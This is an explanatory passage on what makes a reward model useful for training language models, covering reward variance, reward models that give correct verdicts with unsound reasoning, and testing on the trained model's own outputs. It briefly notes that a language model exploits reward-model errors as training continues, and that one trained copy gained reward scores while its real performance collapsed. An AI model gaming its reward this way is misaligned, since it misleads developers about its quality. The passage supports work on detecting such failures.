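A reward model can rank every response correctly and still be of little use for training a language model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with reward variance, which measures how much the scores vary across the responses the language model is likely to write. Suppose it writes two responses equally often. If their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If their scores are 0.51 and 0.49, the ranking is the same but the variance is 0.0001, and training hardly changes the language model because both scores are so close to the average.

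Razin and colleagues prove that, all else being equal, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the variance is 1,600 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 12 times longer. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not solve this in practice, because developers often rescale scores before training.

Their main experiment used a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and replaced human judgement with an existing reward model, ArmoRM. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own responses and responses from a public dataset. A sixth ranked everything exactly as ArmoRM did, but with scores closer together. The table shows how properties of these six reward models correlated with the improvement in the ArmoRM score after one pass through the training prompts.

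| Property of the reward model | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the public dataset | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the language model's own responses | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of reward variance and both accuracies combined | 0.94 |

The negative correlations do not mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward models and the researchers had deliberately designed the perfectly accurate one to train the language model slowly. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because the language model has more time to exploit errors. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own scores the most, but the ArmoRM score did not rise accordingly because the reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the language model.

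### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write an explanation before they choose a response, which allows a check similar to REVEALE's. *R-Align* gives the example of a user whose presentation went badly. The better response is sympathetic and contains a bulleted list, and a reward model may prefer it only because of the list.

*R-Align* compared two reward models that explain their choices, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which scored 87.9% and 88.5% on the pairs from RewardBench 2. It then used each one to train a copy of the same language model. Both copies earned rising scores from their reward models, but on independent tests the copy trained with Qwen3-14B improved while the other's performance collapsed. Qwen3-14B had given unsound reasons for 20.1% of its correct verdicts on the benchmark, and RRM-32B for 36.7% of its own.

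Across all the reward models in the study, ordinary accuracy on these pairs correlated with the training results at 0.38. A stricter score, which counts a correct verdict only if the explanation is also sound, correlated at 0.92. Much of this difference depends on the one collapse. For the six other reward models with published training results, the correlations are 0.66 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 for the stricter score. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged the answers against them, so the stricter score also depends on its judgement.

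### Testing on the model's own responses

A public benchmark contains responses from many language models, but during training the reward model scores only the responses of the model being trained. This difference can reverse the ranking of two reward models. In the main experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained only on the language model's own responses correctly ranked 66.0% of pairs of those responses and 63.0% of pairs from the public dataset. The one trained only on the public dataset achieved 58.7% and 76.2%, respectively. A test on public data would favour the second, although the researchers found that reward models of this sort worked poorly for training language models.

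A tester can therefore draw responses from the language model that the developers intend to train, have people rank them, and measure accuracy and reward variance on them. The tester should repeat the check during training because the responses change. In the example with invented sources, a sample of 20 responses from the original language model would probably miss the problem, but once half of the responses invent a source, a sample of that size would almost certainly include several that do. If people judge these responses without seeing the scores, the tester can compare their judgments with the scores and discover that the reward model overrates the responses before training makes them more common.
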